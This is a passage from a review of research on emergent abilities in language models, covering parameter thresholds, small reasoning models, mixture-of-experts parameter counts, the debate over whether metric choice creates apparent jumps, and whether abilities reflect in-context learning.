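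GPT-3 also passed the arithmetic benchmark at 13 billion parameters, so the size at which models pass the same questions differs fivefold between two model families. It differs fortyfold between easy arithmetic and Word in Context. "Tens of billions" is at best a rough middle of this range.

Each figure is the size of the smallest tested model that succeeded, so the true threshold could be well below it. The next smaller model had 8 billion parameters for FLAN and 62 billion for PaLM. The standard for success is also rather generous. When given fifty examples, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got only 8.4% of three-digit additions and 9.2% of subtractions right, up from about 1% in the next smaller model. That is clearly above chance but too inaccurate to be useful. Without examples, the same model stayed below 1.5% on both, so by any similar standard the smallest model to succeed zero-shot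 at this task had 175 billion parameters.

In their survey, Wei and colleagues plot most results against training compute and recommend viewing emergence as "a function of many correlated variables". People who quoted the survey for a parameter count often left this out.

### How Word in Context misled researchers

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different meanings in "She paid the cheque in at the bank" and "They had a picnic on the bank". The answer is yes or no, so random guessing scores 50%.

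GPT-3 failed completely. With one example in the prompt, all eight models scored between 48.6% and 50.3%, and the lowest score belonged to the largest. With 32 examples the largest model reached 55.3% on the development questions, but the 350-million-parameter model got 55.0% on them, and on the official test the largest model fell back to 49.4%. Brown and colleagues tried several different wordings, none of which worked well. (The zero-shot scores are no help, because they are exactly 0% at every size. Even a coin would do better, so the fault probably lies in the answer format.)

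Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as ANLI. They suggested that the network's design might be the cause. What GPT-3 computes for each token can't depend on later tokens, so it processes the first text without taking the second into account. In a bidirectional model, every token can draw on the whole input. Brown and colleagues proposed building one as large as GPT-3.

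Wei and colleagues point out that the change of design turned out to be unnecessary, because more scale was enough. The suggestion had been a sensible reading of the data, since a 1,400-fold increase in size had made no difference. PaLM, a later Google model that also works from left to right, still did poorly on the task with 62 billion parameters and about as much training compute as GPT-3. With 540 billion parameters and eight times GPT-3's compute, it scored well above chance.

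The design may still have mattered despite PaLM's success. A bidirectional model might have learned the task at a smaller size, and PaLM's training data also differed from GPT-3's. But the case does show how little one can infer when scores stay flat as models grow. All eight earlier models scored at chance level, which was equally compatible with a built-in limit and with a threshold just above the size of the largest model.

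### Smaller models that passed the threshold

The clearest early challenge to the size threshold came within weeks of FLAN. Webson and colleagues tested T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, on 11 datasets from four held-out types of task. It matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on nine of them, with a sixteenth of the parameters. The survey by Wei and colleagues gives the pretraining compute of an 11-billion-parameter model of this type as 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-3's.

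The comparison was careful. Webson and colleagues did not train T0 on any dataset that had been used to test GPT-3. For each dataset, they reported T0's median score across all their prompts instead of picking the best prompt. Thirty-six contributors in eight countries wrote the prompts in response to an open call. T0 also outperformed a large untuned model on 13 of 14 new tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers.

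GPT-3 was, however, a weak baseline on part of this test. T0 beat it on every language inference dataset, but GPT-3 had scored at about chance on the three rounds of ANLI. The two datasets on which T0 fell short, HellaSwag and Winogrande, both involve completing a text, and FLAN's gains had also been poor on that kind of task. GPT-3 also had no instruction tuning, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with that of tuning. It shows that a model needs far fewer than 175 billion parameters to do these tasks zero-shot, but not that pretraining alone would have been enough at 11 billion.

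T0 conflicts more directly with FLAN. Tuning harmed Google's 8-billion-parameter model but helped T0 at 11 billion and even at 3 billion. If 40 tasks use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, they should also use up that of a model with 3 billion. Webson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their prompts were more varied and because T0 was built on T5, which processes its input bidirectionally and was first trained to fill in missing text. T5 had also trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or 100 per parameter, while GPT-3 had trained on fewer than two per parameter. These differences all occur together, so it is hard to know which mattered most, but any of them would mean that the FLAN threshold was specific to one family of models.

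In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA (137 billion parameters) stayed near chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above it. PaLM had used slightly less training compute than GPT-3, so compute cannot explain its lead. The paper mentions better training data, with more computer code and more languages, as a likely reason.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the most extreme case. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on answers people had written, then trained them further to produce the kind of answer people ranked highest. Human raters preferred the answers of the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The raters judged how well an answer served the request, not whether the model had crossed a threshold on some skill, so this is a different kind of evidence. An untuned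 model may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing a list on a web page, and lose the comparison even if it could have answered. Much of what looked like a lack of ability in models of this period was probably a failure to do what the user wanted.

### Models under ten billion parameters in 2025

By 2025, models well below the supposed threshold could do zero-shot tasks that were far beyond GPT-3. The figures in this table come from technical reports by the Chinese developers DeepSeek (January 2025) and Alibaba's Qwen team (May 2025). All the models except GPT-4o write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

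| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 73.8% | 97.0% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 76.0% | 97.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

AIME is a competition for the best American high-school mathematicians. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never right. MATH-500 has 500 easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 has over twenty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but it could not reliably subtract three-digit numbers without examples.

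AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 2024 problems were on the web before Alibaba finished training, so the models may have seen them, but Qwen3-8B still scored 67.3% on the much newer 2025 problems. The developers also trained these models intensively on mathematics, so the scores are weak evidence of ability on tasks without such training.

Size still matters among models trained in the same way, as the two DeepSeek models show. It seems to matter most for factual knowledge. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (2024), with 3.8 billion parameters, answered 69% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-3. On TriviaQA it scored 64%, below GPT-3's 71%, which Microsoft attributed to the smaller model's limited capacity to store facts. This fits with GPT-3's own trivia scores, which rose smoothly with model size. Thousands of unrelated facts may take up more space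 in a network than a method of calculation does.

### What replaced size

The simplest change was more training data. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which is about 4,400 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model. By the 6*ND* rule, training that model took around 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over five times as much as GPT-3 and more than every compute threshold Wei and colleagues list except the one for Word in Context. A model like this rules out a threshold in parameters but is compatible with one in compute. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model of 2026 is another example. Developers accept the extra training compute because a small model takes much less compute to run.

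The quality of the data also changed. GPT-3's training text was mostly web pages that had passed a fairly simple filter. For Qwen3, Alibaba used earlier models to extract text from documents and to write textbooks, exercises and code. A model needs fewer parameters to learn a skill from step-by-step explanations in such material than from scattered examples. Results from T0 and PaLM had already suggested this, though nobody has separated the effect of quality from that of quantity very cleanly.

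Distillation goes further and trains a small model directly on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing small models on about 800,000 answers, most of them with long chains of reasoning from its much larger model R1. This worked better than training a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems it attempts. In one comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, while the same base model reached 72.6% after distillation. Starting from the same version of Qwen3-8B, Alibaba reached 67.6% with reinforcement learning and 74.4% with distillation, which took a tenth of the computing time.

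Distillation makes a small model's score harder to interpret. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model can solve competition problems only because it learned from solutions produced by a model with 671 billion parameters. A model may need to be much larger to develop an ability on its own than to learn it from another model's solutions. If so, new abilities may still appear first in large models and reach smaller ones some months later.

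The other main change is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Spending more time on each question can then partly make up for having a smaller network. Qwen3-8B scores 76.0% on AIME 2024 with reasoning turned on and 29.1% with it turned off, using the same parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore has no single level of ability, so a threshold now has to specify how much the model may write before it answers.

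Instruction tuning was still experimental in 2021, when it appeared to work only in models with more than 8 billion parameters. It is now routine, and developers apply it to models with fewer than one billion.

### Parameter counts in mixture-of-experts models

For many current models, it is unclear which parameter count a threshold would refer to. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its alternative components, called experts, for each token, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total count.

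Parameter counts were already ambiguous in 2021 for GLaM, a Google model that Wei and colleagues compared with FLAN. They label it "64B/64E", for a basic design with 64 billion parameters and 64 experts. It has about 1.2 trillion parameters in total, of which about 97 billion are active for any one token. Depending on which of these three counts is used, GLaM is just over a third, about half, or about seven times the size of GPT-3.

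Active parameters determine the amount of computation, while total parameters determine how much memory the model needs and probably how many facts it can store. Neither count alone is enough to predict performance. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses 8 of its 128 experts at a time, so only 3.3 billion are active. It scored 80.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.0% for Qwen3-8B, which has more than twice as many active parameters, and 81.4% for Qwen3-32B, in which all 32.8 billion are active.

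This model has tens of billions of parameters in total, but fewer active parameters than the FLAN model that instruction tuning made worse. A regulator or auditor who used a parameter threshold to decide which models need testing would reach opposite decisions depending on which count they used. Training compute avoids this ambiguity, but it doesn't account for distillation or the time a model spends reasoning, both of which can raise a small model's scores a great deal.

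## Whether the jump is an effect of how answers are scored

The arithmetic thresholds for GPT-3 and LaMDA come from tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. A model that gets four digits out of five right scores zero, just like a model that gets none right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the apparent jumps come mainly from the choice of scoring method, and that the models themselves improve smoothly. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference (AIhub, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, 2024), and remains the best-known objection to emergent abilities.

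Schaeffer and colleagues call an ability emergent only if it appears both sharply and unpredictably as models grow. Their objection that the jump is an effect of scoring is much stronger against the claim of sharpness than against the claim of unpredictability.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

The argument starts with the loss on a single token of the answer. Suppose this loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, for instance as a power law:

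$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Because the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right token, *p* rises smoothly too:

$$p = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

An exact-match test requires every token to be right. If the answer has *L* tokens, and an error on one token doesn't make errors on the others more likely, then

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} \approx p^L$$

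Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves. For an answer of five tokens it gives these figures:

| Chance of getting each token right (*p*) | Exact match (*p*⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
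| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Exact match rises by 14 percentage points when *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and by 42 points when *p* goes from 0.7 to 0.9. The last column approximates the token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. It falls by one token for every increase of 0.2 in *p*, so on this measure the same models improve at a steady rate.

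Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with *p* = 0.3 gets about one answer in 400 completely right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. A reader may then conclude that the model can't do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few very large models, which leaves wide gaps in the part of the curve where the score rises.

Scaling laws describe the average loss over all text, so they alone can't support the assumption that the loss on one task's answers falls smoothly. The two losses can fall at very different rates. GPT-3's zero-shot subtraction scores rose from 1.35% to 48.3% between the two largest models. According to the formula, the loss per answer token must therefore have fallen by a factor of ln 0.0135 / ln 0.483, or about 5.9, however long the answers were. Over the same range, the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implies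 a fall of only 18% in the average loss.

If each answer had three tokens, for example, the chance of getting a token right would have risen from 24% to 78%. That increase is proportionally smaller than the one in exact-match scores, but it is still large between one model and the next. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on any particular exponent, or even on a power law, so this rough calculation doesn't refute it. But the calculation does mean that a smooth average loss is not enough to explain the jump. GPT-3 must have improved at subtraction much faster than at predicting text in general, and only measurements on the task itself can show whether that improvement was smooth.

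### Multiple-choice questions and the Brier score

The formula *p*^*L* is of little use for multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single letter. For these, the objection is that the usual scoring method gives one point if the model's most probable option is right and nothing otherwise, so a tiny change in the probabilities can turn a failure into a success.

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which uses all the probabilities. For each option, one takes the difference between the model's probability and the ideal value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the results:

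$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{j}(y_j - \hat{p}_j)^2$$

Lower is better. Take a question with four options where option A is right:

| | A (right) | B | C | D | Usual score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.770 |
| Larger model | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.730 |

The two models are nearly the same, and only the Brier score shows this. For reference, a model that had learned nothing about the questions and gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have a Brier score of 0.75.

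### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. The first test used models from the GPT-3 family. In March 2023, OpenAI offered public access to four of these models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers had them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples, so this was not a zero-shot test.

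Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers right than chance would explain. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

Berti and colleagues have several criticisms of this test. They doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one token wrong but is off by 7,000. This criticism is fairly weak, because someone who writes 2724 has added three of the four columns correctly, and a score meant to detect partial progress should give credit for that.

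Berti and colleagues' objection to the graphs is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues used more test data to show that accuracy improves smoothly, but they plotted it on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. That scale is a sensible way to check whether the small models follow the formula, but the rise is still very large for anyone using the models. Berti and colleagues also note that the curves for some answer lengths are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the match with their formula by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests.

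The test also included no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so it can't show whether progress was smooth over the range where the scores jumped.

### Counting the metrics in BIG-Bench

Most other models with reported emergent abilities were not open to the public, so for the second test Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published results from BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if emergence is a property of models and tasks, it should appear under every reasonable metric. They found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a separate list of cases that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% occurred under two metrics, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score.

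To find possible cases automatically, they used an "emergence score" from the original BIG-Bench study. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the results of successively larger models, the score is

$$\pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. In words, it is the total range divided by the size of a typical step. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if it scored over 100. Berti and colleagues consider this far too strict. Four models that get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10, for a score of only 8.5.

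Even a clear jump can fail this test. Results of 25%, 25%, 26%, 25% and 68% give a score of 43. If the third result had been 25% instead of 26%, the typical step would be zero and the score infinite. The score depends heavily on random variation in the flat part of the curve, so the finding of "at most 5 of 39" is weak evidence.

The 92% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from human labels. But it would be more informative if we knew how many tasks use each metric. The 39 metrics include specialised measures of gender bias and fairness, which probably apply to few tasks. If exact match and multiple-choice scoring are the most common metrics, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, so a real jump should also have appeared under the others.

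"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises the problem of chance findings. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and researchers could score each one with about 40 metrics across about 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 curves, and a few are likely to look like jumps by chance.

In the final part of this test, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice scoring and switched to the Brier score, which removed the jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute what this shows. For each of the four tasks, they calculated the Brier score of a model that gives every option the same probability. They assumed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the scores by the number of options, since the published values would otherwise be implausibly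 low. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than this baseline. The smaller models' scores improved smoothly but were still no better than guessing.

### Making jumps appear in vision models

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for certain cutoffs the scores jumped.

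They got a similar effect with handwritten characters. A network's accuracy on single characters increased smoothly with size, but the ability looked emergent when the network got credit only if it classified several characters correctly.

These experiments show that a metric can make scores jump even when the underlying improvement is smooth. They can't show that this happened in language models, because the researchers were free to choose the cutoffs and group sizes that produced the effect.

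### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

In their 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues accepted that exact match can disguise gradual improvement, but called this "at best an incomplete explanation" because many of the emergent tasks are multiple choice, with no long answer to get partly right.

That is a good reply to the formula *p*^*L*, though not to the point about near-ties in multiple-choice scoring. Near-ties can make the score on each question change sharply, but a benchmark result is an average over many questions, so it will jump only if many of them change at about the same model size. This could happen if the smaller models give all the options almost equal probabilities, so that a slight improvement decides many questions at once.

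Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, the loss improved with size even among models of up to 27 billion parameters, whose scores were close to chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the scores jumped.

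On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for the right and wrong options alike, and the two separated only at a certain size, when accuracy rose. The earlier improvement in loss was therefore not progress in telling right from wrong. (One of these tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve may be unreliable.)

Wei and colleagues also scored three writing tasks with metrics that award partial credit, and the jump appeared under every metric. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this evidence by showing that two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can change abruptly themselves. BLEU compares sequences of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and multiplies the results. A three-word answer gets zero even if it matches the reference perfectly, because it contains no four-word sequence.

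A better counterexample is the task of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the loss itself has a large kink on this task, breaking the earlier trend. The explanation based on *p*^*L* depends on a smooth loss, so it can't account for this. Wei also mentions tasks on which larger models first do worse and then suddenly much better. Exact match can't turn steady improvement into a decline, because *p*^*L* rises whenever *p* does.

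Later studies have found abrupt changes even under continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. How well the models learned the facts changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies, even when the researchers measured it by loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases.

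Some of this evidence comes from following a single model through training, not from comparing models of different sizes. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), for example, reports abrupt switches in behaviour during pretraining, even when behaviour is measured by the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. In the same study, performance on ten common datasets was stable. Such results show that a network can change abruptly. This makes real jumps between sizes more plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular jump from 2022 was real.

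By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues also summarise, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. They analysed results for 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and for 4,569 models on the six harder ones. But they pooled models with different designs and training data, so the pooled curve would be gradual even if each model family jumped at a different size.

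### A turning point in the loss

Du and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of continuous metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on 12 datasets in English and Chinese and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, the scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training data, and all of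 them stayed close to chance on these four datasets.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the right option stayed flat until the loss reached the same turning point. The Brier score improved earlier, but only by falling towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives all four options equal probabilities. A model that always chose option A with complete confidence would average 1.5. It could halve this by learning to give all four options equal probabilities, without learning anything about which answers are right.

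This is strong evidence that the flat part of the MMLU curve is not an effect of scoring. The size of the test can't explain it either, because Du and colleagues used 14,042 MMLU questions, enough to keep random variation in a guesser's score to about 0.4 percentage points. An unfamiliar question format is also an unlikely cause, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that the four datasets are harder.

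The result also allows a formula for the size threshold. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, and loss follows a scaling law for a fixed amount of training data, the model must have more than

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters, where *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and *N*₀ and α are constants of the scaling law. More training data lowers this threshold.

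The value of 2.2 applies only to this tokenizer and mix of training text. The researchers didn't apply continuous metrics to the mathematics problems, where the scoring objection is most plausible because the model must write out a chain of reasoning. Scores also climbed gradually after the turning point, so the experiment shows abilities that begin to improve late rather than appear all at once.

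The work of Du and colleagues gives little support for a threshold in zero-shot ability specifically. They tested four of the 12 datasets without examples in the prompt, two on common sense and two on what pronouns refer to. All four were among the datasets on which performance improved smoothly from the start. The four datasets with a turning point were all tested with examples in the prompt.

### Tasks that are all-or-nothing

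Another reply is that the jump can still matter even if the underlying improvement is smooth. Wei gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

The computer science blog Windows on Theory, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares this to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty over a short period. The post argues that much real work is like this, especially reasoning, because it consists of many steps in sequence and one wrong step can spoil the result. If a task has 50 independent steps that must all be right, the effect is much stronger than with a five-token answer:

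| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Some harms can also depend on every step succeeding. An attacker who completes nine of the ten stages of breaking into a computer system may still have no access. For a company deciding whether to release a model, the change from 8% to 61% is therefore real, and the smooth improvement behind it is reassuring only if someone was measuring it.

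This argument needs two qualifications. The steps in real tasks are often not independent, and a model that notices its mistakes can go back and correct them. More importantly, many attackers can try again. A model with *p* = 0.5 on a five-token answer succeeds on average once in 32 attempts, which would look like failure on most graphs, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If failed attempts do little to set the attacker back, and the attacker can tell which attempt worked, the model is dangerous well before its score jumps.

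For harms of this kind, the larger tests that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend are useful for safety whether or not they are right about emergence. A test of 20 questions can't distinguish a success rate of 3% from zero. Where every failure does serious damage, as in running a power grid, the steep part of the curve matters more, because nobody could rely on the model before it reaches that part. Other effects, such as biased or misleading text, probably increase gradually and have no natural threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no research on whether people's judgements of quality have such a threshold.

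### Smooth does not mean predictable

Schaeffer has drawn a broader conclusion than the paper does. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper claims only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and explicitly says that language models may have other emergent abilities.

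The objection does show that a jump in exact-match scores, especially on long answers, is not evidence of an abrupt change in the model, because steady improvement would produce the same curve. A claim of abrupt change therefore needs support from the loss or another continuous measure of the task. The phonetic alphabet task has that support. On the exam questions studied by Du and colleagues, continuous measures support the claim that improvement starts late.

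The objection is much weaker against the claim that these abilities are unpredictable, because a smooth curve drawn after the larger models exist is not a forecast. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper raising the objection doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so "these abilities are still unpredictable" (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*).

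Choosing a measure in advance is also hard. A five-digit sum has obvious parts and a known answer, but Windows on Theory points out that people don't know how to divide many complex tasks into parts that improve predictably, particularly before anyone has solved them. The problem is worse for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

Schaeffer later helped to show that a continuous metric can be hard to predict too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That figure fell to about 40% when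 the metric was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Converting these shares into Brier scores made almost no difference, but converting them into accuracy reduced the correlations further.

The score is hard to predict because a researcher would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.01 to 0.10, and that of a tempting wrong option from 0.005 to 0.20. The right option's share of the two drops from 67% to 33%, and the model now picks the wrong one. This finding corrects the 2023 paper, which had presented continuous metrics as a way to get smooth and predictable results.

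Some forecasts based on continuous measures do work. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project that compared 25 sets of pretraining data. With continuous measures of likelihood, results on five benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, were over 80% predictable from experiments that used 0.01% of the final training compute. Wei's reply to the 2023 paper, which said there was no substantial evidence for predictions of this kind, is now out of date on that point. But these are well-known benchmarks with agreed answers, and forecasting results on them is weak evidence that abilities outside any benchmark can be forecast.

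Partial credit also can't reveal an ability that a model has but doesn't use, such as two-digit addition in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Scoring by edit distance would give that model some credit for near misses in its zero-shot answers, but would not show that a single example raised its score almost fivefold.

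## Whether the ability is only learning from the prompt or from similar tasks

A model might learn a task from the examples in its prompt, or it might have been trained on similar tasks, and better scoring can't show which. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argued for the first explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* and concluded that language models have no hidden dangerous abilities. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested the second in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their evidence is considerably stronger, and their conclusion is narrower.

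### Testing base models without examples

Most of the published evidence for emergent abilities came from tests whose prompts included worked examples. To find out which abilities remain without such examples, Lu and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments with 20 models and 22 tasks. The tasks were 14 that earlier studies had reported as emergent in GPT-3, seven chosen at random from the rest of BIG-Bench, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models had between 60 million and 175 billion parameters. Those from the LLaMA and Falcon families were tested on only four of the tasks.

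The key test used base models, which have had only pretraining and no instruction tuning, and gave them no examples. Their scores should therefore show what pretraining alone produced.

Lu and colleagues used the threshold definition of an emergent ability. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model, the 22 tasks divided as follows:

| Result without examples | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No better than chance | 9 |
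| Above chance, and predictable from smaller models | 9 |
| Above chance and unpredictable, but by less than 5% | 2 |
| Clearly above chance and unpredictable | 2 |

One of the last two tasks tests grammar with made-up words, and the other tests factual knowledge of Hinduism. According to Lu and colleagues, neither needs reasoning, because the first depends on the rules of language and the second on memory. They also confirmed that their method could detect emergence. When they gave instruction-tuned models five examples per prompt, the emergent abilities from earlier studies reappeared.

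The model did better than chance without any help on the nine predictable tasks, which include questions about social situations that Lu and colleagues judged impossible to answer from memory. The model had these abilities, but they don't count as emergent because they were predictable.

### From in-context learning to safety

Lu and colleagues built a broader argument on this result:

1. Examples in a prompt act like training, so success with them does not show that the model already had the ability.
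2. Instruction tuning lets a model use the same mechanism when it gets only an instruction. They call this "implicit in-context learning".
3. In-context learning, memory and knowledge of language can therefore explain what models do, and no ability to reason has emerged.
4. There is then no reason to expect hidden hazardous abilities, such as dangerous forms of planning, to appear as models grow.

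Lu and colleagues accept that people can misuse language models, for instance to write fake news, and they do not rule out that future AI systems could threaten humanity. Press reports could easily omit these limits on their conclusion.

### Whether the base model understood the request

A base model continues text, so it may fail a task because it does not treat the prompt as a request. Lu and colleagues ran into this problem early on, when the models responded to questions by adding more answer options or even new questions. They rewrote the prompts as sentences to complete, ending in words such as "the correct answer is". For scoring, a program chose the answer option closest in meaning to the model's output. They also read 50 outputs per task themselves, and some of the results suggest that the problem had not gone away:

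| Task | Guessing | Program's score | Score by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a speaker implies | 48% | 58% | 6% |
| Whether one sentence entails another | 48% | 48% | 14% |
| Whether a claim is true | 49% | 52% | 34% |
| Grammar with made-up words | 24% | 34% | 22% |
| Knowledge of Hinduism | 25% | 52% | 54% |
| Common-sense questions | 20% | 36% | 54% |

Guessing on the first task would give about 24 correct answers out of 50, but the reader found only three. A model can't choose the wrong one of two options that consistently unless it has some information about the right one. More likely, most of its outputs contained no usable answer. Lu and colleagues say the base models understood what the tasks required, because they answered "yes" or "no" to questions about causes. The models may have understood those questions, but the broader claim is hard to reconcile with a score of 6% on the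 first task.

The hand-marked sample also leaves only one of the two emergent abilities, because the grammar score falls below chance. When the prompt asked only for the letter of an option, GPT-3 beat chance on seven tasks instead of 13, and the one clear, unpredictable gain was on questions about physics. Zero-shot scores are therefore a minimum estimate of a base model's abilities and can't show that it is unable to reason.

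### Whether examples count as training

The claim that examples in a prompt act like training rests partly on experiments with simple regression problems, in which a network reading examples appears to carry out something like the algorithm that adjusts parameters in training. The evidence for language models is mixed. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) cites a study that contradicts this account and others in which examples mainly help a model identify a task it has already learned.

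The mechanism affects Lu and colleagues' argument, although they say it does not. If examples teach a skill, the ability comes from the prompt, but if they only show the model which task to do, it already had the skill and the zero-shot test failed to detect it. Both probably happen, depending on the task. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 suddenly succeeded at two-digit addition after a single solved sum, and it is much more plausible that the sum identified the task, since one sum is not enough to teach addition.

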